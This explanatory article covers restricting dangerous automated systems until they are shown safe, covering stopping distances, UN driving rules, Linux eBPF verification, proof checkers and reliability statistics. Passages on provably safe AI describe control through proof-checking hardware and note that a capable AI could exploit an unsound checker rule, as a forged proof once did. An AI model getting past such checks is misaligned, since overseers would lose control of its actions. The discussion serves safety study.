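# Restricting safety-critical automated systems until they are shown to be safe

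## The principle and its basic terms

Restriction until safety is shown is a design principle for automated systems that could cause serious harm. A machine or program not yet shown to be safe may operate only within limits, which loosen when someone supplies evidence of its safety. Versions of the principle apply to railway signals, particle accelerators and driverless taxis, and people disagree about how far it should apply to advanced AI models. A restricted system does less useful work, and sometimes the restriction itself causes harm.

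### A vehicle with a limited view

A vehicle approaching a bend or a bank of fog can confirm that the road is clear only up to some distance d. Beyond that, the road may be empty, or a broken-down lorry may be blocking it. To be sure of not hitting a stationary obstacle, the vehicle must be able to stop within d.

Stopping has two stages. During the reaction time t the vehicle keeps its speed v and covers a distance vt. It then brakes at a steady rate a and covers a further v²/2a. At the highest acceptable speed the two distances add up to exactly d:

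vt + v²/(2a) = d

Multiplying through by 2a gives the quadratic v² + 2atv − 2ad = 0, and its positive solution is

v = a(√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

If the reaction time is 1 second and the braking rate is 5 m/s², the formula gives a speed of 17.9 metres per second, or about 64 km/h, for 50 metres of clear view. The vehicle travels about 18 metres before braking and 32 while braking. The speed falls to 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h, with 20 metres of clear view, with 10 metres for each stage, and to zero with no clear view.

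A vehicle that can see only 20 metres of road before a bend has to slow to 36 km/h even if the next kilometre is empty, because its allowed speed depends on how much of the road it can confirm is clear.

Human drivers have the same duty. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, the official British guidance, tells them to be able to stop "well within the distance you can see to be clear". "Well" implies a margin, which the formula does not include because it stops the vehicle exactly at the edge of its view. An oncoming car would require an even larger margin.

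Reaction time and braking need evidence too, as well as the view. *Stopping distances*, a page from the British road-safety charity Brake, reports that the official stopping distances assume a reaction time of 0.67 seconds, whereas a literature review by the research organisation TRL put the average at 1.5 seconds. With a 50-metre view, the maximum safe speed is 69 km/h for a reaction time of 0.67 seconds and 58 km/h for 1.5 seconds. Braking matters more. On a slippery surface that limits deceleration to 2 m/s², the maximum is 44 km/h with the same view and a one-second reaction time.

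UN Regulation No. 157, a law for automated cars from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is built on this arithmetic. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads without the driver steering. The manufacturer declares how far ahead the sensors can detect other road users, and that range caps the speed. The regulation assumes braking at 5 m/s² and gives no reaction time, but above 60 km/h its figures closely match the formula with a reaction time of half a second.

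| Clear view or detection range | Formula, t = 1 s | Formula, t = 0.5 s | Highest speed under Regulation No. 157 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 m | 64 km/h | 72 km/h | 70 km/h |
| 60 m | 72 km/h | 80 km/h | 80 km/h |
| 90 m | 91 km/h | 99 km/h | 100 km/h |
| 150 m | 123 km/h | 131 km/h | 130 km/h |

The declared range is the maximum in good conditions. When rain or a slippery surface shortens the actual range or makes braking less effective, the system must lower its maximum speed to match.

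### The four parts

Stated generally, the principle has four parts:

- a default: the system starts out restricted, and stays so if nobody does anything;
- a standard of evidence: a statement, made in advance, of what would count as showing that the system is safe enough for a given use;
- a fallback state: the condition that the system enters when permission is missing or withdrawn;
- a route out: a way for the system to gain permission by meeting the standard.

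"Restriction" here means any limit on what a system may do, from a lower speed or a smaller area to a full stop. "Permission" is the signal or decision that lets the system operate beyond that limit.

Regulation No. 157 has all four. The default is that the lane-keeping system stays off unless every condition on a list holds. Among other things, no failure may be present, the weather and the road must be suitable, and the road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The standard of evidence includes the detection ranges in the table. If a condition lapses while the car is moving, the system asks the driver to take over, and if the driver does not respond it carries out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", such as pulling over to a safe stop. That is the fallback. As for the route out, the driver can switch the system on again once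 the conditions hold, and a manufacturer that wants a higher speed limit can demonstrate a longer detection range. (Above 60 km/h the car must also be able to change lanes by itself during a minimum risk manoeuvre.)

Permission in this case works on two timescales. An approval authority grants it once to a type of vehicle, based on tests and documents. On the road, permission then depends from moment to moment on whether the vehicle can drive safely in the current conditions. For example, a car with an approved range of 150 metres still should not drive at 130 km/h in fog.

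The default and fallback states can also differ. A driving system can safely stay off while the car is parked, but simply switching off at motorway speed is unsafe, which is why the regulation requires a handover and a manoeuvre.

A permanent ban lacks the fourth part. It may start from the same fear of harm, but no evidence will lift it, so it doesn't need a standard of evidence either. In practice, a standard that nobody can meet, such as "show that nothing can go wrong", also works as a ban. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains that computer security aims to prevent all unauthorised use, so proving success would mean showing that one had anticipated every possible threat. "Shown to be safe" therefore has to mean something weaker than a proof that harm is impossible.

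The UN's newer rules for fully driverless vehicles instead compare the system with a human driver, a standard that could separate good systems from bad ones. According to UN News (2026), automated driving must match or exceed that of a competent human driver, and manufacturers must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports, and built them around a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

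### Hazards, checkers and the two errors

A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to serious harm. Here, the hazard is that the vehicle is travelling too fast to stop within the distance it can see. The lorry beyond the bend is not a hazard in this sense, because it is not a condition of the vehicle. The hazard exists on every blind bend that the vehicle takes at 90 km/h, including the many where nothing is in the way, so getting through such bends without a crash is weak evidence that the speed was safe.

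An interlock is a device that blocks an operation unless stated conditions hold. The list of conditions in Regulation No. 157 works as an interlock. It includes a self-check. In the regulation's example, the system must have detected at least one object at or beyond its declared range since the car started. A detection is needed to show that the sensor works, because a blind sensor and a working sensor on an empty road both report no obstacles.

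A checker is a component or body, separate from the system, that decides whether safety has been shown. Under Regulation No. 157, an independent testing body called a "technical service" takes this role when it measures whether the sensors detect a road user at the declared distance. The car's self-check is useful, but it does not qualify as a checker because the system is checking itself.

Any checker can make two kinds of error: a false permission, which lets an unsafe system run, and a false restriction, which holds back a safe one. Suppose a sensor scores each stretch of road from 0 to 10 for how clear it looks, and the vehicle proceeds if the score is above 6. In 1,000 approaches, the road is blocked 100 times and clear 900 times. The vehicle wrongly drives towards 10 of the blocked stretches and wrongly stops at 45 of the clear ones. Its designers decide that 10 is too many and raise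 the threshold to 8. The vehicle then drives towards only 1 blocked stretch but stops at 270 clear ones.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Some blocked roads look clearer than some clear roads, so their scores overlap, and a threshold inside the overlap misclassifies some cases. Moving the threshold changes which cases are misclassified but doesn't eliminate the errors. At the extreme, a vehicle that never moves makes no false permissions but makes a false restriction on every clear road.

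Designers can sometimes reduce both kinds of error at once. If they had been ignoring half of what the sensor measured, they could do this by using all of it. They could also shrink the overlap by collecting better evidence, with a second kind of sensor or a longer view. But once a checker makes good use of a fixed body of evidence, reducing one kind of error increases the other. In the example, avoiding 9 false permissions adds 225 false restrictions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does, which the scores don't measure.

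### Permission rather than exclusion

The best-known statement of the default comes from computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder, computer scientists at MIT, listed eight design principles for protecting stored information. Their second, "fail-safe defaults", reads: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Under permission, a user or program has no access to a file unless a rule grants it, whereas exclusion allows access unless a rule forbids it.

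Saltzer and Schroeder credit the principle to E. Glaser in 1965. A footnote in their paper, reproduced in Levchenko's lecture slides *Principles* (2017), explains that for ideas from other fields, the paper credits whoever first noticed their use for computer protection, who may not be the inventor. Long before computers existed, for example, railways kept signals at danger until a signaller had reason to clear them.

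Saltzer and Schroeder give three reasons for denying access by default. First, a cautious designer should have to explain why something should be accessible, not why it shouldn't. Second, the designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some objects, and it is safer to deny access to those. Third, a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse people who should get in, and they soon notice. If the mechanism instead works by excluding people, a fault tends to let in those it should keep out, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

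The second reason also applies to physical machines. A vehicle that stops only for obstacles on a list, such as cars, pedestrians, cyclists and fallen trees, will drive into a sofa that has fallen off a van, because sofas are not on the list. A vehicle that proceeds only over surface it has recognised as clear road will stop for the sofa, even though its designers never considered sofas.

The third reason applies less well to whole systems. A user who cannot open a file complains within minutes, and someone can check whether the refusal was a mistake. When a whole system is kept out of service, a mistaken restriction may go unnoticed, because the runs that would have shown the system to be safe never take place. The argument also depends on refusal being safe, which is often true for files but open to objection elsewhere.

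Saltzer and Schroeder present the eight principles as lessons of experience, without measurements. They write that the principles are not absolute rules and "serve best as warnings" that a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look. Smith (2012), reviewing the list, counts fail-safe defaults among the five principles that still thrive. Security specialists now often call it "deny by default", but Smith regards this as a narrower version for access control and notes that the original wording also suits safety and control systems. His example is a shop's emergency exit, which stays locked to people outside but opens for people inside in an emergency. The door's safe default depends on which side a person is standing.

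### Three neighbouring ideas

Fail-safe design has a similar name to this principle, but it concerns what happens when a part breaks. In a traditional railway semaphore, a broken cable lets the arm return to the danger position. On a train with air brakes, pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe applies them. Restriction until safety is shown also covers cases where nothing has broken. At the blind bend, the sensors, brakes and software may all be working, but the vehicle must still slow down because it lacks evidence about the road. Fail-safe parts are also useful here, because they are a good way to ensure that a system reaches its fallback state when the power or signal is lost.

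Fault tolerance means continuing to work despite a failure. An airliner can keep flying after an engine fails, and some aircraft carry three computers that run the same calculation so that two can override a faulty third. Engineers design for this when stopping would itself be dangerous. A fault-tolerant system can still be unsafe, because three computers running the same flawed program will produce the same wrong answer. Such a system may still need restriction, and its ability to survive failures is one piece of the evidence a checker would want.

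In public policy, the precautionary principle usually holds that governments may, or should, act against a threat of serious harm before the science is certain. Its critics argue over how much certainty and how much cost should count. Like the principle of restricting automated systems until they are shown to be safe, it concerns acting under doubt, but it applies to whole activities, such as fishing or the sale of a chemical. By itself it does not specify a fallback state or a test for lifting the measure, so a government could satisfy it with a permanent ban.

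## Why a system cannot in general certify itself

Under Regulation No. 157, a car tests its own sensors, but a separate body measures whether they perform as the manufacturer declared. Without that body, the car would have to prove its own safety, and three limits restrict how far any system can do this. Rice's theorem limits what any algorithm can decide about programs, wherever the algorithm runs. The theorems of Gödel and Löb limit how far a reasoner can prove that its own reasoning is sound. In practice, a broken or hijacked system may also certify itself as safe when it is not.

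### No algorithm can judge every program

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This result is known as Rice's theorem. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem applies to properties such as "never opens the valve", but not to "has fewer than 100 lines", which describes the program's text rather than its behaviour.

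The proof rests on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every program and input. Suppose an algorithm H could. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of a program and runs H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. If H outputs "stops", D loops for ever, and if H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. When D is given its own text, H's output about D is wrong in either case.

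Suppose a tool could decide, for every program, whether it ever opens the valve. For any program P and input x, we can write a program Q that runs P on x, with P's outputs disconnected from the valve, and then opens the valve. Q opens the valve exactly when P stops on x, so the tool could be used to solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so the tool cannot exist. The same construction works for any other non-trivial property of behaviour. We choose a program that differs from an endless loop in that property, and make Q behave like that program once P has stopped.

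Some particular programs can still be proved safe. For example, a program that contains no command to the valve will never open it. A tool can even give a verdict on every program if it refuses whatever it cannot prove safe. Such a tool never permits an unsafe program, but it must refuse infinitely many safe ones. If there were only finitely many, its designers could add them to a list of exceptions and obtain the perfect tool that Rice ruled out.

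The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so an exhaustive search could settle the question in principle. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, which is too many to search in practice.

Rice's theorem applies equally to an outside checker and to a system that examines itself, so it is not a reason to prefer an outside checker. It does explain why a cautious checker rejects some safe systems.

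### Why a reasoner cannot vouch for all its own proofs

Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern self-certification in formal systems, which consist of fixed axioms and rules of deduction. An example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency (his second incompleteness theorem). Martin Löb showed in 1955 that such a system can prove "if A is provable in this system, then A is true" only when it can prove A.

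To see why, let A be "the valve will never open", and suppose that a reasoner can prove in advance that any proof it finds of A would be correct. The textbook chapter *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the formal derivation, which in words runs as follows:

1. Construct a sentence C that is equivalent to "if C is provable, then A". Gödel's method of coding sentences as numbers makes this kind of self-reference possible.
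2. Suppose C is provable. Then the reasoner can prove "if C is provable, then A". It can also prove that C is provable, since checking a proof is mechanical. Together these give a proof of A. So if C is provable, A is provable.
3. By the assumption of trust, if A is provable, then A is true. So if C is provable, A is true.
4. The last sentence of step 3 is equivalent to C, so the reasoner has now proved C.
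5. C is therefore provable, and by step 3, A is true.

The reasoner has proved, without examining the valve, that the valve will never open. If it trusts its proofs on every subject, it can prove in the same way that the valve will open, and that 0 = 1. Gödel's theorem is the special case in which A is the statement 0 = 1.

An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency, so a system's proof of its own consistency is no reason to believe that it is consistent. For systems covered by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, such a proof would show that the system is inconsistent.

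In a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked what this limit means for an AI that modifies itself. The logician Nik Weaver restates several of their cases in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). In one, a machine may take an action only after verifying a statement A. It builds an assistant that reasons by the same rules to search for a proof. When the assistant reports that it has found one, the machine can conclude that A is provable, but not that A is true, so it has to check the proof line by line even though the outcome is certain. In another case, the machine can prove that a proof exists, but the proof is too long to write out.

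The designer could add a rule that a proof of "A is provable" also permits the action. Weaver points out that this handles both of these cases but not every case. The machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half, and then neither rule applies. Weaver's solution is a system that can prove that all its theorems are "assertible", meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting them. To stay consistent, the system has no general rule for inferring that a statement is true because it is assertible. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about self-referring sentences, and offers two replacements that avoid this.

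An outside checker can prove things that the system cannot. For example, adding the axiom "T is consistent" to a system T gives a larger system that proves T's consistency in one line. But the larger system cannot prove its own consistency, and adding another axiom produces a system with the same limitation. The one-line proof also would not reassure anyone who doubted T, because the larger system assumes everything that T assumes and more. A better outside proof uses different assumptions. *Gödel II*, a set of lecture slides by Norrish, gives the example of Gerhard Gentzen, who proved Peano arithmetic consistent in a system that was different but not stronger. The checker needs an assumption that the system lacks and that people have separate grounds to believe.

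These theorems matter little for most machines. For example, they don't prevent a brake controller from proving a specific claim about its stopping distance. They start to matter when a system has to approve a reasoner at least as powerful as itself, such as its own upgraded version.

### A faulty system can issue a faulty certificate

Self-certification has a practical limit in every machine, because whatever makes the machine dangerous may also corrupt its reports about its own safety. A badly calibrated sensor that overstates how much road is clear may also overstate its own range in a self-test, and an attacker who controls a program also controls what it reports. If unsafe systems report that they are safe as often as safe ones do, the report is not evidence of safety.

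The checker therefore has to be independent, meaning that a fault in the system does not cause a matching fault in the checker. Separate hardware is not enough if the system and the checker run the same flawed program. The system must also be unable to alter the checker or choose the standard it applies.

The system may still supply the evidence that it is safe. A mathematical proof is unusually good for this purpose because it is valid if every step follows, even if its author is dishonest.

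### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux, which runs on an enormous number of computers, has a checker that works this way. Its kernel, the core of the operating system, has access to all of a computer's memory. Users can extend the kernel with small programs in a format called eBPF, for tasks such as filtering network traffic. A stray memory access in one of these programs could crash the machine or expose its secrets, so a component called the verifier examines each program first. The kernel runs a program only if it passes checks that it uses memory safely and always finishes. If a program fails, the kernel keeps running without it, and the programmer can revise it and try again.

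The verifier simulates the program instruction by instruction along its possible paths, as the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page explains. It records the range of values that each register, a small storage slot in the processor, might hold. If the program tests whether a register's value is greater than 8, the verifier records a minimum of 9 on the branch where the test succeeds and a maximum of 8 on the other. The verifier rejects a program that reads a register before anything has written to it, or that might read outside the memory it is allowed to use.

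Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes two records, one after the other, into a buffer of 800 bytes. The first takes up u bytes, where u is somewhere between 0 and 800, and the second may use only the remaining 800 − u. If u is 300, the second record has at most 500 bytes and ends no later than byte 800. The same holds for every other value of u:

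u + (800 − u) = 800

The verifier, however, records only that the starting point and the length each lie between 0 and 800, not that one determines the other. It therefore adds the two maximums, gets a possible end point of 1,600, and rejects the program.

This false restriction arises because the verifier uses a simple method that treats each value separately. Rice's theorem makes some false restrictions unavoidable, but the verifier could avoid this one by tracking relationships between values, although that would make the kernel's analysis slower and more complicated.

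This simplicity makes programmers' work harder. A compiler, the tool that translates their code for the machine, may rearrange a program without changing what it does, and the verifier may then reject it. *Rex* describes these rejections as a serious usability problem and presents a system for writing kernel extensions in the programming language Rust. The system relies on Rust's safety rules, plus some checks while the extension runs. Cai and colleagues object that the kernel would then have to trust the Rust runtime.

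The verifier also makes false permissions, because it has bugs. Sun and Su, in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, attribute the continuing bugs to the verifier's complexity and frequent updates. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) reports that researchers had formally verified parts of the verifier, including some of its range calculations, but that nobody had comprehensively investigated whether its safety guarantees hold. Making the verifier more sophisticated would reduce false restrictions, but each addition could introduce a bug that lets an unsafe program through.

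### Letting the applicant supply the proof

Proof-carrying code avoids some of this conflict by dividing the work. In the version Necula and Lee introduced in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), the kernel publishes a safety policy. Anyone who wants to run a program in the kernel attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the policy, and the kernel checks the proof. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, either the check fails or the program still obeys the policy. In Necula and Lee's tests on network packet filters, each proof was checked once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds.

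The division is useful because finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. A search may try millions of dead ends, whereas a checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule.

Hao Sun and Zhendong Su of ETH Zurich applied the idea to false rejections by the eBPF verifier in *Prove It to the Kernel* (2025). In their system, called BCF, the existing verifier runs as usual until it reaches an operation it cannot prove safe. The kernel then writes down the condition under which the operation would cause harm and sends it to a solver, a program outside the kernel that tries to prove the condition can never hold. For the 800-byte buffer, the condition is that u lies between 0 and 800 and that u + (800 − u) is greater than 800. This simplifies to 800 > 800, which is impossible. The full proof has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long, mainly because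 it has to deal with how the processor stores numbers. If the kernel's proof checker accepts the proof, the verifier continues.

*Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025), a proposal to the Linux developers, puts the size of solvers at more than 500,000 lines of code and that of a proof checker at about 5,000. The kernel has to trust the checker but not the solvers.

Sun's test set began as 1,588 compiled program files, some built from the same source code with different settings. To remove near-duplicates, Sun kept only those that led the verifier through different analyses, which left 512. The ordinary verifier had rejected all 512. With BCF, it accepted 403, or 79%. That is the acceptance rate for previously rejected programs, not for eBPF programs in general, and it doesn't show how many of the other 109 were safe. The largest proofs, at about 8 megabytes, took around three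 seconds to check.

A small checker can still be wrong. When Cai and colleagues set out to prove BCF's checker correct, they found 13 bugs. One was in a rule for comparing products that holds for ordinary whole numbers but not for a computer's fixed-size numbers. In 8-bit arithmetic, where values run from −128 to 127, 64 × 2 wraps round to −128. Cai and colleagues used this rule to forge a 13-step proof that "refutes" any condition, and a kernel with BCF's checker accepted it. An attacker could use such a forgery to get an unsafe program past a safety check.

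Another bug made the checker accept any equation at certain steps without examining it. Steps of this kind made up 7.2% of the proof steps in BCF's own evaluation. Valid proofs still passed, so normal use did not reveal the fault. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned about such faults.

Cai and colleagues built a replacement checker called Keel. They wrote its specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and proved that any checker meeting the specification accepts a proof only if the dangerous condition is impossible. They then proved that Keel's C code meets the specification, which took more than 52,000 lines of Lean. Keel also limits its time and memory use in proportion to the size of its input, and rejects any proof that exceeds those limits. In tests, Keel rejected the forgeries. On the 1,588 program files, its results matched those of BCF's checker, with 1,226 accepted,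 and it checked proofs 1.3 times as fast.

Two AI tools, Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon, helped write Keel's code and proofs. Cai and colleagues did not need to trust either tool, because Lean checked every proof.

The parts that must still be trusted include the C compiler, the mathematical model of how the kernel behaves, and the part of the verifier that writes down the dangerous condition. If that condition is wrong, even a flawless proof will refute the wrong condition. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype from the Technical University of Munich that goes further than BCF by moving the whole search for proofs out of the kernel. So far it works for a subset of programs, and its designers say that defining a shared safety policy is a central problem.

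### Proofs for powerful AI

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending proof-carrying code to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as code with a proof that it meets a specification. People would keep control of the specification, with help from AI. Special hardware would run only code with a valid proof, and machines such as drones and DNA synthesisers would require proofs before acting. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the rules automatically.

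Their main argument is that even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem, so people could check its proofs without knowing whether it shares their goals. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark adds that a complete proof checker can be as short as 350 lines of Python. The forged BCF proofs show that this argument depends on a sound checker. The solver's honesty was irrelevant, as they argued, but a false theorem got through because the checker had a faulty rule. A very capable AI would be good at finding such rules, which makes a short checker, or a verified one like Keel, more important.

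Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the code that comes with proofs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy for formal proof. Instead, other software would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it in a simpler form. In Tegmark's example, a small network learned to add binary numbers, and an automated tool turned its method into Python code. The researchers then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. But binary addition has an exact definition, and it is far from clear that this approach would work for a system that writes legal advice or plans experiments.

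Critics object that a proof covers a mathematical model, not the world. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argues that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Goertzel also doubts that anyone could prove that a practical AGI would never stray far from its original goal. The paper also quotes Shane Legg, another AI researcher, who suspects that proving any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. This seems too strong as a general claim, since researchers have proved important properties of entire operating-system kernels. But they designed those kernels with proof in mind, and nobody designs large neural networks that way.

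The vehicle with a 50-metre view may drive at 64 km/h if its reaction time is 1 second and it brakes at 5 m/s². Given those two figures, someone could prove that software obeying this limit always stops in time. On a slippery road where the brakes manage only 2 m/s², the proof would still be valid, but its assumption about braking would be false. The car would need about 97 metres to stop, and it would hit a stationary lorry at the edge of its view at about 50 km/h.

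The essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* accepts that all such proofs are conditional and argues that they are useful anyway. In its approach, formal proof shows that the basic software is free of certain errors, and engineers measure how often the sensors fail. A set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety defines what a car must do to avoid causing an accident, and a further proof shows that a car following them will not cause one if its sensors are correct and other road users obey the law. A neural network that nobody has proved safe can do the driving, because a simpler, proven program blocks any output that would break the rules. The proof has to cover only that program, so the network does not have to certify itself.

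This is a good answer for cars, where engineers can state the rules and measure the failure rates, though it limits risk rather than guaranteeing safety. It is a much weaker answer in general. The essay does not claim to solve AI safety as a whole, and concedes that such guarantees would not stop a strongly superhuman AI from finding "devious edge cases" or exploiting new physics. Tegmark and Omohundro also want DNA synthesisers to require proof that a product is safe for humans, which would take a reliable model of how the human body responds to a new pathogen. The essay calls fully modelling this "effectively impossible" and suggests allowing only what seems reasonably sure to be safe, which would also wrongly block many more safe products.

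## How much evidence is enough to lift a restriction

Engineers rarely have a proof that covers everything a machine might do, so they mostly argue for safety from tests and experience. The simplest evidence is that the system has run for a long time without anything going wrong. The rarer the feared failure, the less this shows, because a dangerous system can also run for a long time without causing harm.

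### What a clean record shows

Suppose a vehicle has serious failures at an average rate of λ per mile. Its chance of covering n miles without one is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−λn) when λ is small. By convention, statisticians often rule out any rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting the chance to 5% gives

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λn = ln 20 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/n

After n miles without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n per mile. For 3 million miles, the limit is about one failure per million miles. A vehicle with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a failure. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the vehicle's failure rate is within the limit.

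*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n as about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

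That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the fleet needs 435 million miles. With two, it needs 578 million. Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers, not just no worse, takes even more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a true death rate 20% below the human one would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. For a 5% improvement, it would have to drive 215 billion. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' death rate before they went on sale.

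### What the robotaxi record settles

Driverless fleets have grown much larger since that calculation. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes data on 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. If nobody had died in a crash during those miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 1.09. The fleet would have passed 275 million miles within about another week at the pace Waymo reported earlier in the year, which was over 4 million miles a week.

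But the bound holds only for a record with no deaths. In August 2026 a car hit a man in Dallas and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's statistics count crashes regardless of fault, so this death would count. The company does not report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles to detect a statistically significant difference from the human rate. At that rate, 271 million miles would produce only about three deaths.

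Less severe crashes happen often enough for Waymo to compare its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. The counts in this table are inferred from Waymo's percentages. The upper limits use the same reasoning as the 3/n bound, extended to records that include some failures.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes to June 2026 | 95% upper limit per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
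| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | 0.76 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | 0.36 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Chance cannot explain gaps of this size. The benchmarks are open to more doubt, because Waymo chose the method and its injury benchmark includes an estimate of unreported human crashes. But even if the true human rates were half the benchmarks, all three upper limits would still be below them. The crash counts come from reports that a federal order requires, and Waymo publishes the data for others to check.

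The record shows that this fleet, on these streets, has been in far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is still unknown whether the fleet is safer than a sober, attentive driver. It is also unknown how the death rates compare. The result was measured in a particular operating domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and tasks in which a system is allowed to work. The comparison leaves out motorways, and the cities have no appreciable snowfall. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance.

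### Software that must almost never fail

Some systems have to meet a much stricter standard than cars do. For civil airliners, the most often quoted requirement is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But by the 3/n bound, showing that a system meets it would take 3 billion hours of testing without such a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one test machine or 340 years for a thousand running at once.

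Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that nobody can demonstrate such rates by testing software before it enters service. They also worked out what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after t hours of clean running. The chance of a further s hours without failure is

t/(t + s)

When s equals t, this is one half. A thousand clean hours therefore justify only even odds on the next thousand.

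Debugging might supply some of the missing evidence, since each failure in testing reveals a fault that programmers can remove. But the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, which leaves those that rarely cause failures. In one military-style command and control system, reaching an expected 289 units of running time before the next failure took testing 22 times that long. Reaching 1,054 units took testing 70 times that long. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

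The developer's track record is another possible source of evidence. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes justify 90% confidence, which is useful but leaves a chance of failure far above one in a billion. This calculation also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and software engineers have no agreed measure of similarity. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good track record with a long failure-free test gives only a modest improvement.

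Ultra-reliable software may exist. Some systems have shown very low failure rates over years of use in many copies, but it is difficult to know in advance which systems will do so. In *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) still considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before operation.

Aviation certifiers responded by asking for good development practice and documentation, without a numerical failure rate for software. The approach in British nuclear guidelines seems better where it is feasible. Under those guidelines, plant designers were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n bound, 30,000 realistic test demands without a failure are enough to show that rate. Separate safety mechanisms then have to supply the rest of the protection. In general, a system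 needs less evidence when its failure can do less harm, so a restriction can make an untestable safety claim testable.

### What an update does to earlier evidence

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, but developers change software all the time, often to make it safer. A correction can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it could be than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain high confidence in a correction except to run the changed program for a long time without the correction causing a failure.

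Taken strictly, this means that every release starts again from zero miles. At 4 million miles a week, a new release of Waymo's software would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, or three and a half weeks, to show a rate of such crashes below the human benchmark. Showing the same for deaths would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 16 months. Few developers would freeze their software for that long, and they shouldn't if they know of a dangerous fault.

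Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because, it says, dividing them would leave too little data for each. The pooled crash rate is a fair measure of the fleet's record so far, but it is weaker evidence about the next release. A new fault could affect every car at once while 271 million older miles kept the average low. Waymo accepts that the fleet's past record and the safety of a new release are separate questions, and it evaluates each release before deployment.

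When a system is changed, how much of the earlier evidence still applies depends on what the change can affect. If engineers alter the route planner but leave a separate emergency-braking unit untouched, most of the evidence about that unit still holds. In a system where every part influences every other, such as a retrained neural network, it is much harder to tell which evidence still holds. Keeping safety functions separate and simple therefore makes updates easier to justify.

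### Claim, argument and evidence

No single test covers all of this, so developers combine different kinds of evidence in a structured argument called a safety case. A safety case states a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each of those with evidence. The UN built its rules for driverless vehicles on this kind of argument.

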